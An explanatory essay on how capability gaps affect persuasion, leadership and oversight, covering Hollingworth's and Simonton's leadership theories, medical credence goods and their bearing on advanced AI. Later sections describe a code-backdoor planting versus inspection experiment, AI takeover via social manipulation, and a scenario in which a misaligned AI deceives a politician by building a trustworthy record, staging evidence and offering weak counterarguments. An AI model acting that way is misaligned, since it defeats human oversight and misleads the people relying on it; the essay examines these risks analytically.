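# Capability gaps as barriers to persuasion, leadership and oversight

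## What a capability gap is and the two directions in which it could matter

A capability gap is a difference in relevant ability between two parties, such as a physician and a patient, a chess grandmaster and a beginner, or an AI system and the people who use it. When the gap is large, the stronger party may fail to persuade or lead the weaker one, and the weaker party may be unable to tell whether the stronger one is right. Psychologists who study leadership have mostly written about the first problem, while computer scientists working on AI safety have mostly written about the second.

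Medicine has both problems. Staff at a hospital clinic in Melbourne tell patients which medicines to stop before an operation, and when. Tse, Baghdadi and colleagues asked 156 of these patients on the day of surgery what they had done (*Assessing Patient Understanding and Adherence to Preoperative Medication Advice*, 2025). Sixty-five of them (41.7%) had not followed the advice. About a third of those had forgotten it, another third had misunderstood it, and 18.5% had gone against it on purpose.

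Some of the trouble is vocabulary. *Accuracy in Patient Understanding of Common Medical Phrases* (Gotlieb, Praska and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 215 adults at the Minnesota State Fair. Only 21% knew that "impressive" findings on an X-ray are generally bad news, while 79% knew that a "progressing" tumor is. More education made no significant difference for most of the phrases, so the gap seems to be more in knowledge of jargon than in general ability. Doctors can close much of it by using simpler words. Only 11% understood "NPO", but 75% understood "nothing by mouth", which means the same thing.

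Even a patient who understands the advice perfectly still has to decide whether it is any good. In *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Felix Gottschalk and colleagues at ETH Zurich sent a test patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists, and 28% of them recommended treatment. He was a man in his twenties with one superficial cavity, according to The Journalist's Resource, and under the Swiss guidelines a dentist should leave such a cavity unfilled and check it again in a year. The researchers knew this, but an ordinary patient would have known only that a dentist wanted to fill a tooth, and he could not have learned from the filling whether he had needed it. Economists call such services credence goods. *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods* explains that the customer cannot identify what he needs beforehand and may be unable to verify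 what he received.

A capability gap is always specific to some task or subject, so none of this makes the physician more capable than the patient in general. *Organising Research and Development for evidence-informed health care* points out that patients know far more about their own families and circumstances, which can matter to the decision.

### Influence and oversight

Influence means changing what others believe or do. The most obvious way is by argument, in which the stronger party gives reasons and the weaker party weighs them. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a philosophical study of how laypeople can choose between rival experts, explains what this requires. The listener must have grounds for believing the premises and must see that they support the conclusion. The obstacle is what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth a novice cannot check, either because he does not understand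 the words or because he understands them but has no means of assessing them.

OpenStax's *The Nature of Leadership*, part of a management textbook, defines leadership as an influence relationship between people who depend on one another to reach a goal. Leadership requires the followers' acceptance, so a company can appoint a manager whom nobody follows. A capability gap could therefore prevent someone from leading a group, for example because the members find that person remote, even if the person's arguments are as sound as before.

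Deference means accepting a recommendation because of its source's record, without judging its grounds. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) notes that patients do this routinely and often legitimately. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) gives the usual case for it, the track-record argument: if a source is reliably more accurate than you are, mixing your own judgment into its verdict risks making the result worse. For example, if the source is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions and you are right on 70%, with independent errors, you will disagree in 32% of cases, and the source will be right in 89% of those disagreements.

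Lange does not think this justifies switching off one's own judgment. He proposes deferring to a proven AI system by default, but not when the question lies outside its tested domain, it has shown recurring errors, a comparable authority disagrees, or the user has reasons the system plausibly did not consider. There is some evidence that unthinking deference does harm. In an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, cited in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than people who stayed engaged with the reasoning.

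People can defer to a speaker without understanding the subject, so a gap too wide for argument to work might leave deference intact or even strengthen it. Argument and deference are also hard to separate in practice. Goldman describes a listener who cannot follow a debate but infers that one speaker knows more because that speaker rebuts every point while the other rebuts none. The listener has heard an argument but used it as a reason to defer. Goldman thinks this inference can be reasonable, but warns that a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can give the same impression.

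Oversight runs in the opposite direction, from the weaker party to the stronger. It means judging, correcting or training a system on the basis of one's own evaluation of it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when necessary, which takes both the understanding to recognize when to act and the control to do it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) repeats from earlier work that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see the risk, self-control, and the motivation to do the job properly. The dental patient has the power to intervene, since he can get up and leave, but he lacks the knowledge to tell whether he should. A capability gap weakens oversight by leaving the overseer without that knowledge. If the patient accepts the filling because the dentist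 has a good reputation, he is deferring to the dentist rather than overseeing the treatment, even if he signs a consent form.

European law already rests on the assumption that people can understand the AI systems they oversee. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the AI Act requires suppliers to deliver high-risk systems in a form that enables overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it. It is an open question whether anyone can meet that standard for a system much more capable than its overseers. This is the problem of scalable oversight, which *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes as supervising AI whose capabilities may exceed people's ability to assess correctness. The "oversight gap" in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) is different from a capability gap. It is the shortfall between the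 oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets, which can widen because of cost or negligence as well as a lack of expertise.

### Four possible answers

A large capability gap might hinder influence, oversight, both, or neither. Which of these is true matters a great deal when an AI system's aims may be wrong.

If the gap hinders only influence, people find the system unconvincing or unintelligible but can still check its work. A system with bad aims then persuades few people, and they catch what it does. The harm comes when its aims are good and people miss out on advice that would have helped them, as the clinic's advice would have helped the patients in Melbourne. If the gap hinders only oversight, the system can talk people into things they cannot evaluate. This may do little harm if its aims are good, but if they are bad, nothing in its exchanges with users stops it.

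If the gap hinders both influence and oversight, people neither follow the system nor see what it is doing, and their safety depends on how much it can do without anyone's agreement. This also matters when the gap hinders only influence, because a system with access to money or computers can act without convincing anybody. If the gap hinders neither, the stronger party is a useful colleague whose work others can check.

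Failed influence is also usually easier to notice than failed oversight, which looks like success. Two of the Melbourne patients stopped their blood-thinning drugs too late, and the hospital cancelled their operations. But a patient with an unnecessary filling goes home satisfied, and researchers could count the bad recommendations only because they knew the right answer in advance. People also cannot accept poor oversight on the grounds that the system's aims are good, because oversight is a large part of how they would find out what those aims are.

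### How studies measure a gap

Studies of people usually express a gap in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. IQ tests convert raw results to a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. About 84% of people score below 115, one standard deviation above the average, and about 98% score below 130, two above. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton's theory of leadership, for example, holds that listeners can still follow a speaker at a gap of about one standard deviation.

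On an ideal normal curve, about one person in 30,000 is more than four standard deviations above the average, and about one in a billion is more than six above, which would be about eight people alive today. An IQ is a rank among people, so the scale doesn't extend to the very large gaps that worry writers on AI risk, because no people are at that level.

Researchers use Elo ratings to measure capability gaps in games and in many comparisons between AI models. The difference between two ratings predicts how often each side wins. A player who leads by $d$ points has an expected score of $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$, so a 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss. Experiments that pair a weak AI model with a strong one often report the gap as a difference in model size (the number of adjustable values in the model) or training compute (the amount of calculation used to train it).

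These measures have no common scale. IQ compares a person with other people of the same age. Elo compares a player with a particular pool of opponents at a particular contest, so a 400-point gap in chess has little in common, beyond the formula, with a 400-point gap on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on which chatbot gave the better answer. Size and compute are inputs, and a model with ten times the parameters is not ten times as able in any sense that carries over to people. Converting one scale into another would require measuring the same people or models on both, then showing that the relation holds outside the sample.

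Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that an AI system's IQ score does not establish its wider ability. If performance on IQ puzzles indicates wider ability in humans, it does so because the two go together in humans, and the same link cannot be assumed in a machine. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also deny that any non-arbitrary single scale of intelligence exists, because there are too many kinds of goals and environments and no principled way to weight them. This counts against a single overall gap between AI and humans, but not against a gap at a stated task.

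In late 2026, the strongest AI systems outperform most people, and often specialists, at mathematics, programming and much of the other work that can be done entirely on a computer. They are superhuman at some tasks and subhuman at others, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel name manual dexterity as one of their weaknesses. The same person can therefore be less capable than an AI system at one task and more capable at the next.

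### The size of a gap and the level at which it sits

Two pairs can have the same capability gap between their members but be at very different absolute levels. Goldman points out that someone who holds slightly fewer false beliefs than a thoroughly misinformed community is ahead of it but is still not an expert. Lange similarly holds that being an authority for someone requires only knowing substantially more than that person does, while being an expert requires meeting an absolute standard.

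*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives this idea a mathematical form for AI systems by relating a model's general Elo rating to its rating at a particular task. Extra general ability makes no difference below some minimum (the average toddler loses every game of chess) or above some ceiling (two perfect players of tic-tac-toe always tie). Between those points, the task rating rises linearly with the general rating.

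Suppose the rising stretch runs from 1000 to 1400 points of general Elo, and each point in it adds one point of Elo at the task. A 400-point gap in general Elo then makes no difference between players at 600 and 1000, who are equally bad at the task, or between players at 1400 and 1800, who both perform it perfectly. But with the same gap, a player at 1400 beats a player at 1000 about ten times for every loss. When Engels and colleagues had language models write programs to play a simple counting game, the results showed roughly this shape, with some deviations among the weaker models.

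Even without a gap, the models' level of general ability can decide which side has the advantage. In another game from Engels and colleagues, one model plants a hidden malicious behavior in a program and a second model inspects the code. The fitted line for planting starts lower than the line for inspecting but climbs more steeply as general ability rises. Between two equally capable models, the inspector therefore has the advantage at low levels of ability and the saboteur at high ones. The crossing point seems to lie at or above the top of the range they tested, because even their strongest saboteurs did not significantly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest inspectors. Stronger saboteurs were no better at hiding backdoors and gained mainly by writing ones that worked.

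## The view that a large gap limits the stronger party's influence

People who think that someone can be too intelligent to lead often cite Leta Hollingworth, a psychologist at Teachers College in New York who studied gifted children from 1916 until her death in 1939. In *Children Above 180 IQ Stanford-Binet*, Hollingworth (1942) held that a child who leads other children has to be more intelligent than they are, but not by too much. She thought that once the difference passes "about 30 points of IQ", a pattern of leadership will generally fail to form, or will break up.

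Popular accounts have turned this into a general rule about conversation. Early Retirement Extreme's *democracy hollingworth and the ingenuity gap*, a blog post, credits Hollingworth's research with showing that people can communicate across about two standard deviations of IQ. But Discover Magazine's *The Myth of The 30 IQ Point "Communication Range"* says that Hollingworth never used the term "communication range", and that Grady Towers probably coined it in 1987, when he inferred a limit on communication from her remark about leadership. The version of the remark in the article begins "Observation shows", which is stronger than the 1942 book's wording, "Observation of children suggests".

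Hollingworth made the remark in passing and gave no data for it. In 23 years of searching in and around New York, she found only twelve children with IQs of 180 or more. She knew many other gifted children from special classes in the city's schools, so the 30-point figure probably isn't based on those twelve alone. But she did not say how many groups she watched, or how far apart their leaders and followers were in IQ.

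It is also unclear how large a gap she had in mind. In her day, a child's IQ was their mental age, as measured by the tests, divided by their real age and multiplied by 100. A ten-year-old with an IQ of 130 performed like an average thirteen-year-old, so 30 points at that age meant three years of development, a difference that has no equivalent among adults. In standard deviations, 30 points is about 2.5 based on the spread of scores in the first American sample of 905 schoolchildren, but about 1.8 based on the wider spread in the 1937 revision of the test.

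Hollingworth herself gives a counterexample. An eleven-year-old boy with an IQ close to 180 ran for class president at a high school where his classmates were around sixteen. When a rival's supporter objected to a president in knee pants, the boy gestured to a portrait of George Washington and said that Washington had worn them too. He won by a large majority. Hollingworth treats him as a rare exception with unusual political gifts. But an eleven-year-old with that IQ would perform on the tests like someone of nearly twenty, so the gap in ability between him and his classmates may have been much smaller than the gap in IQ.

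Hollingworth's cases help show how a gap can limit influence. A six-year-old with an IQ of 187 used words his playmates didn't know and kept trying to organize their games around distant goals, which they resented. A seven-year-old with an IQ of 178 brought his favorite books to school, and his classmates threw them on the floor and pulled his hair. In 1931, Hollingworth knew of six young children with IQs above 180, and all but one had conspicuous difficulty playing with others. The exception went to a private school where a number of the pupils tested above 140. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the difficulty came from the gap between the children and their classmates rather than from high intelligence itself.

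Some of the trouble was unrelated to intelligence, since older children who might have followed the six-year-old's ideas turned him away for being too little. Hollingworth expected many of these problems to disappear by adulthood, when people can choose like-minded company. She still believed that an IQ between about 125 and 155 was best for winning other people's confidence, and that people at 170 or above were too intelligent for most of those they met to understand.

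### Simonton's four models

*Intelligence and Personal Influence in Groups* (1985), by the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, presents a theory that quantifies this idea. *Abstracts 1-199*, Simonton's list of his own papers, describes the theory as four models, each of which adds a consideration to the one before. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017), which tested the theory on managers, explains the models in more detail. The models use an IQ scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 16.

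The *superiority* model assumes that people accept whoever seems best at solving problems. A leader's influence then depends on the share of the group that is less intelligent than the leader. For a leader of average intelligence, this share is 50%. Sixteen more IQ points raise it to 84%, and another sixteen raise it to 98%. In this model, more intelligence never reduces influence, but it adds very little beyond an IQ of about 120.

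The *comprehension* model adds that people have to understand a leader to follow them. According to Antonakis and colleagues, a leader can lose followers by proposing solutions that are harder to grasp, talking in a more complicated way, or seeming too cerebral to be one of the group. Simonton sets the limit at about one standard deviation, so only people between the leader's own level and 16 points below it count as potential followers. This band holds the most people when it is centered on the average. It includes 38% of the group for a leader at 108, whose band runs from 92 to 108, but only 14% for a leader at 132.

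A leader at 108 has another problem, which is that 31% of the group is more intelligent and can find fault with what he proposes. The *criticism* model therefore subtracts the people above the leader from those who can follow. Let $z$ be the leader's height above the group's average, in standard deviations, and let $\Phi(z)$ be the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$. The leader's net influence is then

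$$N(z) = [\Phi(z) - \Phi(z-1)] - [1 - \Phi(z)] = 2\Phi(z) - \Phi(z-1) - 1.$$

At the peak, a small step up or down makes no difference, so the slope of $N$ is zero. The slope of $\Phi$ at any point is the height of the bell curve there, which is proportional to $e^{-z^2/2}$. Setting the slope of $N$ to zero gives

$$2e^{-z^2/2} = e^{-(z-1)^2/2}.$$

Taking logarithms of both sides gives $\ln 2 = z - \tfrac{1}{2}$, so the peak is at $z = \tfrac{1}{2} + \ln 2 \approx 1.19$, or an IQ of 119.

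A leader who moves up past one person loses a critic and gains a potential follower. Meanwhile, someone at the bottom of the band becomes too far below the leader to be influenced. The gains and losses balance at the level where people are half as common as they are one standard deviation lower.

| Height above the average (SD) | IQ | Share below the leader | Share able to follow | Share above the leader | Net influence |
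|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | −0.16 |
| 0.5 | 108 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 116 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 1.19 | 119 | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 132 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 148 | 0.999 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.02 |

The curve is fairly flat around the peak, so a leader with an IQ of 116 does almost as well as one with an IQ of 119. Influence falls much more at higher IQs. At three standard deviations above the mean, the leader has practically no critics, but only one person in fifty can follow. At four, only about one in 760 can.

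These numbers come from assumptions rather than observations of groups, and some of the assumptions are crude. One is that a person 15 points below the leader understands everything, while a person 17 points below understands nothing. Another is that each critic cancels exactly one follower. It is worth checking how much the result depends on these assumptions.

If people can follow a leader who is up to $w$ standard deviations above them, the same steps put the peak at

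$$z = \frac{w}{2} + \frac{\ln 2}{w}.$$

This general formula follows from Simonton's assumptions, and anyone who rejects them can reject it too. With $w = 1$, it again puts the peak at 1.19 standard deviations. With $w = 2$, which on this scale is close to Hollingworth's 30 points, the peak is at 1.35, or an IQ of about 122. Doubling the comprehension range moves the peak by less than three points, so a study that found a peak near 120 would support the general shape of the theory but would be very weak evidence about how far below a leader people can be and still follow. The range matters much more for leaders far above the group. At three standard deviations, net influence is 0.16 if $w = 2$, but only 0.02 if $w = 1$.

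The peak also depends on how much weight criticism carries. If each critic cancels $k$ followers and the comprehension range is one standard deviation, the peak is at $\tfrac{1}{2} + \ln(1+k)$. With $k = 0$, this is the comprehension model's peak of 108, and with $k = 1$ it is the criticism model's 119. Antonakis and colleagues say that the best gap should be smaller in groups that care mostly about social and emotional needs than in groups that care mostly about getting a task done. The formula gives the same pattern if task-focused groups listen more to critics.

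The *stratification* model allows for differences in average intelligence between groups, such as those that presumably exist between juvenile gangs and national parliaments. The best IQ for a leader rises with the group's average. If the average is 110, the best IQ is about 129. Simonton predicts that the most influential member will be 8 to 20 points above the average member, depending on which version of the model applies.

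The theory is therefore about gaps rather than intelligence as such. A person with an IQ of 148 could hardly lead an average group, but would be about right for a group with an average of 129. Hollingworth similarly wrote that the most intelligent children could develop as leaders only in special classes. The stratification model also suggests that someone far above the general public might still influence it by persuading a small group of very able people, who might then persuade others closer to the average. The theory doesn't rule this out, because it describes influence within one group.

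Simonton's theory is about whom people accept as a leader, and that person may not be the one who would lead them best. Scientific American notes that in earlier research, groups with smarter leaders did better on objective measures. The psychologist Cecil Gibb, whom Antonakis and colleagues quote, believed that cleverer leaders govern more wisely, but that most people would rather be governed badly by people they can understand. If Gibb was right, a group that rejects a very capable leader is worse off for it, much as the Melbourne patients were when they misunderstood good advice.

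### Whether leaders speak at their own level

The decline in influence depends on the assumption that leaders talk at their own level. Antonakis and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a very intelligent leader who simplifies the message may seem condescending to less intelligent people and unsophisticated to everyone else. They accept that if leaders could simplify the message and people at every level accepted it, comprehension would stop mattering and the superiority model would be right.

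In the equations, if everyone below the leader can follow him, the term $\Phi(z-1)$ disappears and net influence becomes $2\Phi(z) - 1$, which keeps rising with the leader's intelligence. A much weaker ability to simplify would also prevent the decline. Suppose a leader can address only one band of listeners at a time, still one standard deviation wide, but can choose any band at or below his own level. He would choose the one from 92 to 108, which holds 38% of the group. As his intelligence increases, he keeps those followers and has fewer critics, so his net influence rises toward 0.38, twice the peak in the criticism model.

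Doctors can do this to some extent, for example by saying "nothing by mouth" instead of "NPO". It is harder when the difficulty lies in the reasoning instead of the vocabulary, or when experts and laypeople hear the same speech, as when a politician appears on television. A chatbot that talks to each user privately mostly avoids the second problem, because it can give a physicist and a ten-year-old different explanations.

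Using simpler words may not help a leader who seems remote. Followers who want a leader like themselves may reject one they understand well. Antonakis and colleagues take this possibility seriously, and it lends the view some support even when a leader can easily simplify. But it concerns how people see other members of their group. It may not apply to advice from a doctor or a machine, because nobody expects either to be a typical member.

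Simonton's comprehension model also leaves out deference. It treats people who cannot follow a leader's reasoning as beyond the leader's influence, although they might still go along because the leader has usually been right. The superiority model comes closer to allowing for this, since it assumes that people can recognize a better problem-solver. A leader's influence therefore depends a good deal on whether people can tell that the leader is more capable without understanding how the leader thinks. They can do this in chess, where they see who wins, but it is much harder in politics or business, where results come late and have many causes.

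The view is strongest for a leader who has to address a mixed audience in person, on matters that are hard to simplify, and who has no record that anyone can check. There is good reason to expect such a leader's influence to fall as the gap grows. The theory is less reliable for a system far above every human being, because the system would be beyond the range of human IQ scores and may be very good at explaining things. Taken literally, the theory implies that such a system would have no influence at all, because nobody would be within a standard deviation of it.

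### The application to AI

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman criticized the scenario in which AI systems with long-term goals of their own take control from humanity. They fully expected AI to surpass people in many technical and creative fields, but doubted that this would make it much better than people at running companies or countries.

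Barak and Edelman begin by arguing that some kinds of work take much longer to judge than others. Engineers can test a bridge's design before they build it, but nobody can assess a company's ten-year strategy with confidence until the company has tried it. The world is also hard to predict over such long periods. Elaborate weather models forecast the next few days much better than simple rules do, but their advantage shrinks as the forecast reaches further ahead, and eventually a simple rule does about as well. Barak and Edelman expect the same with strategy, where they think extra intelligence would add very little foresight past some point.

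Barak and Edelman also think that AI systems that plan for themselves should be compared with people who have AI engineers and advisors, rather than, as is usual, with people alone. They imagine two competing firms, one led by a human chief executive with such help and the other run entirely by AI. Both firms have excellent engineers, so the AI firm's advantage would have to come from its leadership. That advantage will be small if events cannot be predicted beyond a certain point.

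Barak and Edelman compare an AI advisor with an AI chief executive. The advisor recommends a decision and explains how it would improve something people can measure. For example, it might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The AI chief executive follows a strategy that may have no short explanation, like a chess program that sacrifices its queen because it has found an answer to every possible reply. People would have to follow such a strategy blindly, and Barak and Edelman doubt that sensible company boards would agree to that.

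This part of their essay comes closest to Simonton's comprehension model, since people refuse to follow a plan because they can't understand it. A track record could overcome the refusal, as it has for chess programs, but a record in long-term strategy would take many years to build. Another of Barak and Edelman's points counts against a narrow comprehension range. Checking an answer is usually easier than finding it, so a complex system may be able to explain its reasoning to a much simpler one. Quantum mechanics took centuries of work to discover, and undergraduates now learn it. If most good plans are like quantum mechanics, a very capable AI could explain them to people. The chess example is relevant only if many of the best plans can't be explained in this way.

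Barak and Edelman argue that if the ability to process a lot of information were the key to leading companies or countries, chief executives and politicians would come from the top 0.1% in test scores, and in Swedish data they don't. This suggests that intelligence is not the main thing that gets people to the top, but it is weaker evidence that more intelligence helps less at higher levels. Suppose intelligence helps people gain power to the same extent at every level, but many other things help too, so the correlation between intelligence and power is 0.3. If both follow a normal curve, people four standard deviations above average in power will average only 1.2 standard deviations above average in intelligence. Leaders would then have good but unremarkable scores even though more intelligence always helped.

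They say less about persuasion. They doubt that AI could gain much from "social manipulation", and support this mainly with a remark about how hard it is to talk a dog out of a bone. Their argument about unpredictable strategy does not support this doubt, because persuading somebody in a conversation is, by their own definition, closer to a short-term task, since it soon becomes clear whether the person has agreed. They expect AI to have its greatest advantage at short-term tasks. A system might therefore be no better than a good politician at planning the next ten years and still be much better at persuading people in conversation.

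Part of the essay is also out of date. Barak and Edelman expected useful AI to have mostly short-term goals, partly because, they wrote, reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, had achieved very limited success outside games and other simple settings. That described AI in 2022 better than it does now. But the claim about unpredictability does not depend on how people train AI systems, because if nobody can forecast the economy ten years ahead, a better training method won't change that.

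In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that people often conflate two meanings of "intelligence". One is the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, which would make Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin the most intelligent people alive and Stalin the most intelligent person ever. The other is skill with abstract ideas, but the most powerful people are not the best at this, and Patel notes that physicists are not running the world.

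Patel thinks power comes mostly from having enough authority and trust to get large numbers of people to cooperate. An American president, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government as legitimate. Patel thinks strategy games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people about power, because they isolate and reward a kind of clever reasoning that counts for much less in real life. AI companies train their systems in skills such as coding, but being very good at coding would not give a system authority or trust.

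Intelligence may matter more to groups than to the individuals in them. Patel cites the economist Garett Jones, who finds that IQ is only modestly related to a person's income, but a country's average IQ is strongly related to how well it does. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain had many people like him and built a global empire. Patel therefore expects highly automated firms to beat other firms through ordinary business competition, and does not expect a single AI to outthink everyone else.

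A reader replying to the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that an AI system could run as thousands of nearly identical copies rather than as a single individual. The copies could share the same goals and cooperate in ways that people would struggle to stop or even notice. Patel's own argument strengthens this objection, because if intelligence is useful mainly in large groups that work well together, a system that can create its own group is in a good position. Patel considers only what follows from technical ability, and does not deny that AI could seek power or that a machine could have a politician's skills as well as a physicist's.

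Patel, like Barak and Edelman, argues that additional intelligence brings little additional power. This is a weaker claim than Simonton's that beyond a certain point more intelligence reduces influence. It is closer to the superiority model, in which influence levels off but never falls. In that model, however, influence levels off where nearly everyone accepts the leader, so diminishing returns do not by themselves show that a very capable system would have little influence.

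If Simonton's decline applied to AI, a system would find it harder to win people over as it became more capable, which would give some protection against a system with bad aims. There would be less protection if extra capability only added little influence, because the system would keep the influence it already had. It could also gain more from a good track record, or from a company putting it in charge of something.

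## The view that influence grows with the gap

Many writers on AI risk expect the opposite of Simonton's decline. They think a system far more capable than people would also be far better at influencing what people believe and do. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom includes "social manipulation" among six "cognitive superpowers" that could help an AI system take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, lists the others as strategizing, hacking, technology research, economic productivity and improving its own intelligence. A system that excelled at social manipulation could talk its way out of human control, win supporters and steer people toward the decisions it wanted.

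Bostrom calls an ability a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilization combined, so an AI system with this level of social skill would have to outdo all politicians, advertisers and preachers together. A system that started without such skill could develop it later if it was good at AI research.

The same summary quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom expects a superintelligent computer to compare to people as people compare to mice. Davis asks whether the computer might be more like an elephant compared to a mouse. An elephant is far more intelligent than a mouse, but it can't get mice to do much. Anyone who expects influence to grow with the gap therefore has to explain how greater intelligence would produce influence.

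### Speaking at the listener's level

One explanation is that a more capable speaker is also better at being understood. Scott Alexander, who helped write the AI 2027 forecast, calls persuasion a normal human skill in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025). He suspects that charismatic people are good at it because they learn more from each conversation than others do, and he sees no reason a superintelligent system couldn't do the same. He would find it strange if a system could invent starships but not handle a social situation.

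To explain something well, a speaker has to predict what the listener already knows and where he will get lost. A system that predicted this accurately could try hundreds of explanations on its model of the listener and say only the one that worked. Simonton fixes the comprehension range at one standard deviation for everybody, but on this view the range widens as the speaker becomes more capable.

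The result depends heavily on how much the range widens. Suppose the range is one standard deviation for a leader of average intelligence. If it widens by a full standard deviation for each standard deviation the leader is above average, the leader never loses a follower, and net influence in the criticism model rises toward 0.84. If it widens by only half as much, net influence peaks at 0.47, when the leader is about 1.7 standard deviations above average, then drops to 0.31 at three and 0.16 at four. In this model, capable speakers keep gaining influence only if their ability to simplify keeps up with the gap.

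A system might also lack practice at persuading people. AI systems learn about people largely from text, which may teach them to predict what people do without teaching them how to change it. Developers who wanted to train a system to persuade would have to pay large numbers of people to argue with it, or use a cheaper substitute, such as another AI system, and hope that people respond the same way. But AI companies already have records of many conversations with chatbots, including some in which users admit they changed their minds. Alexander's point about learning from few examples also applies here, since a system that learns quickly needs less practice.

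### The dog and the bone

In reply to Bostrom's list, Barak and Edelman wrote that anyone who has tried to get a bone from a dog, or a toy from a child, knows that an intelligence advantage has diminishing returns. The gap between a person and a dog is much wider than any in Simonton's theory, and a person can't reason a dog into giving up a bone.

One reader of the essay replied that people are still clearly better at this than another dog would be. A person can distract the dog, or offer it something it wants more than the bone. The reader accepted that returns to intelligence might diminish, but did not think they were negligible. Some people are much more persuasive than others, often because they work out what the other person's view depends on. The reader had seen people at workshops struggle to learn this because they had to keep several ideas in mind at once.

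A person can use a piece of sausage to influence a dog that couldn't understand an argument. The person only has to understand the dog, and a wide capability gap doesn't prevent that. This is a serious problem for any theory in which influence depends on the weaker party understanding the stronger one.

Barak and Edelman still have a point. A Nobel Prize winner is probably no better at getting the bone from the dog than the ten-year-old next door, and a dog trainer is better than both. The trainer's advantage is knowing about dogs, and past some level general intelligence may add little to that. Having a sausage to offer also helps. People have so much influence over dogs partly because they own the food and can open the doors. A system with nothing to offer would have less influence than one that could pay people, or that had read their private messages and could blackmail them. Some people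 count bribery and blackmail as "superpersuasion", which is much more plausible under that definition than if the word covers only talk.

Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, draws the opposite conclusion from parents and children. In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, he suggests that AI systems far more capable than people might be able to change human preferences easily, as parents can change a five-year-old's. Parents sometimes use coercion or manipulation, but often they just point out consequences or introduce the child to something new. A child of Christian parents, for example, will probably believe in God. Kulveit thinks adults might eventually need the kind of legal protection that children have now.

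Children are somewhat harder to mold. They have strong preferences, and they choose much of what their parents buy and watch. But a parent who loses the fight over a toy still decides which toys, books and neighbors the child encounters, and over ten years that probably matters more. Barak and Edelman's example is about getting someone to give up a thing he wants right now, which is about the hardest kind of persuasion and a poor guide to what slower methods could do.

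### Deferring to whoever keeps being right

An early 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum for discussion of AI and rationality, argues that more capable AIs may have more influence because people have reason to defer to them. In *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, the author says people should picture a persuasive AI as an excellent adviser, whom it is in their interest to trust, rather than as the salesman they tend to imagine.

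The author's main example is an AI system trying to make a busy politician believe that a longtime aide is secretly undermining her. The system tells her this directly, and her chief of staff tells her that the aide has hardly been at work. A think tank publishes a report criticizing the aide's foreign policy advice, and constituents send angry emails about an issue he told her to ignore. The system is in some way behind all of this. When she asks it for evidence on the other side, it gives her the weakest counterarguments available. She also remembers that the last time she dismissed one of its warnings, about an infrastructure bill, her state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs.

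Her trust is not stupid, because the track-record argument for deference applies to her. If the system is right on a share $p$ of yes-or-no questions and she is right on a share $q$, with independent errors, the system is right in a share

$$\frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q)+q(1-p)}$$

of their disagreements. If she is right 70% of the time, the system wins 63% of them when it is right 80% of the time, and 98% when it is right 99% of the time. The wider the gap, the more she loses by trusting her own judgment, whether or not she understands the system's reasoning. Of all the arguments for influence growing with the gap, this seems to be the best.

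But the calculation assumes that the system's errors are honest. A system that gave 999 good recommendations and then told one carefully chosen lie would have a record of 99.9%. She could learn from that record how often the system is right, but almost nothing about what it does on the rare occasion when it gains by deceiving her.

She is also relying on the system outside the area where it has proved itself, one of the cases where Lange advises against deference. It earned her trust on matters like infrastructure, where mistakes eventually show, but she may never find out whether the aide was loyal. The company boards that Barak and Edelman describe might make the same mistake by following a strategy they couldn't understand, on the grounds that the system had been right about everything else for two years.

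The author lists other things that shape what people believe, such as what their colleagues think, how often they hear a claim, and whether it suits their interests and self-image. A system that advises a whole government could exploit most of these at once. The author thinks a determined effort to check claims is the hardest thing to exploit, but expects that most officials will not make that effort, and that those who distrust the AI will work more slowly and lose out to those who trust it. Checking can also backfire. MIT Sloan describes a study of consultants in which a chatbot responded to their checks by arguing harder, even when it was wrong.

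The author thinks such a system could get most people to accept something slightly crazy, like the aide's betrayal, but not that 1 + 1 = 3. The scenario assumes that AI outperforms people at every job they can do remotely and tries hard to deceive them, that different AI systems collude, and that nobody has taken precautions. A rival system might expose the lie, but the author doubts that it would always be willing and able to.

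A commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* objected that the AI would be in much the same position as today's technical advisers, who also have their own agendas and often exaggerate the threats their field deals with. Politicians trust these advisers too much or too little, and democracies still survive. The commenter expected AI to cause similar trouble unless the world became so confusing that politicians could no longer understand their choices even with rival advisers' help, and the simple default options also became catastrophic.

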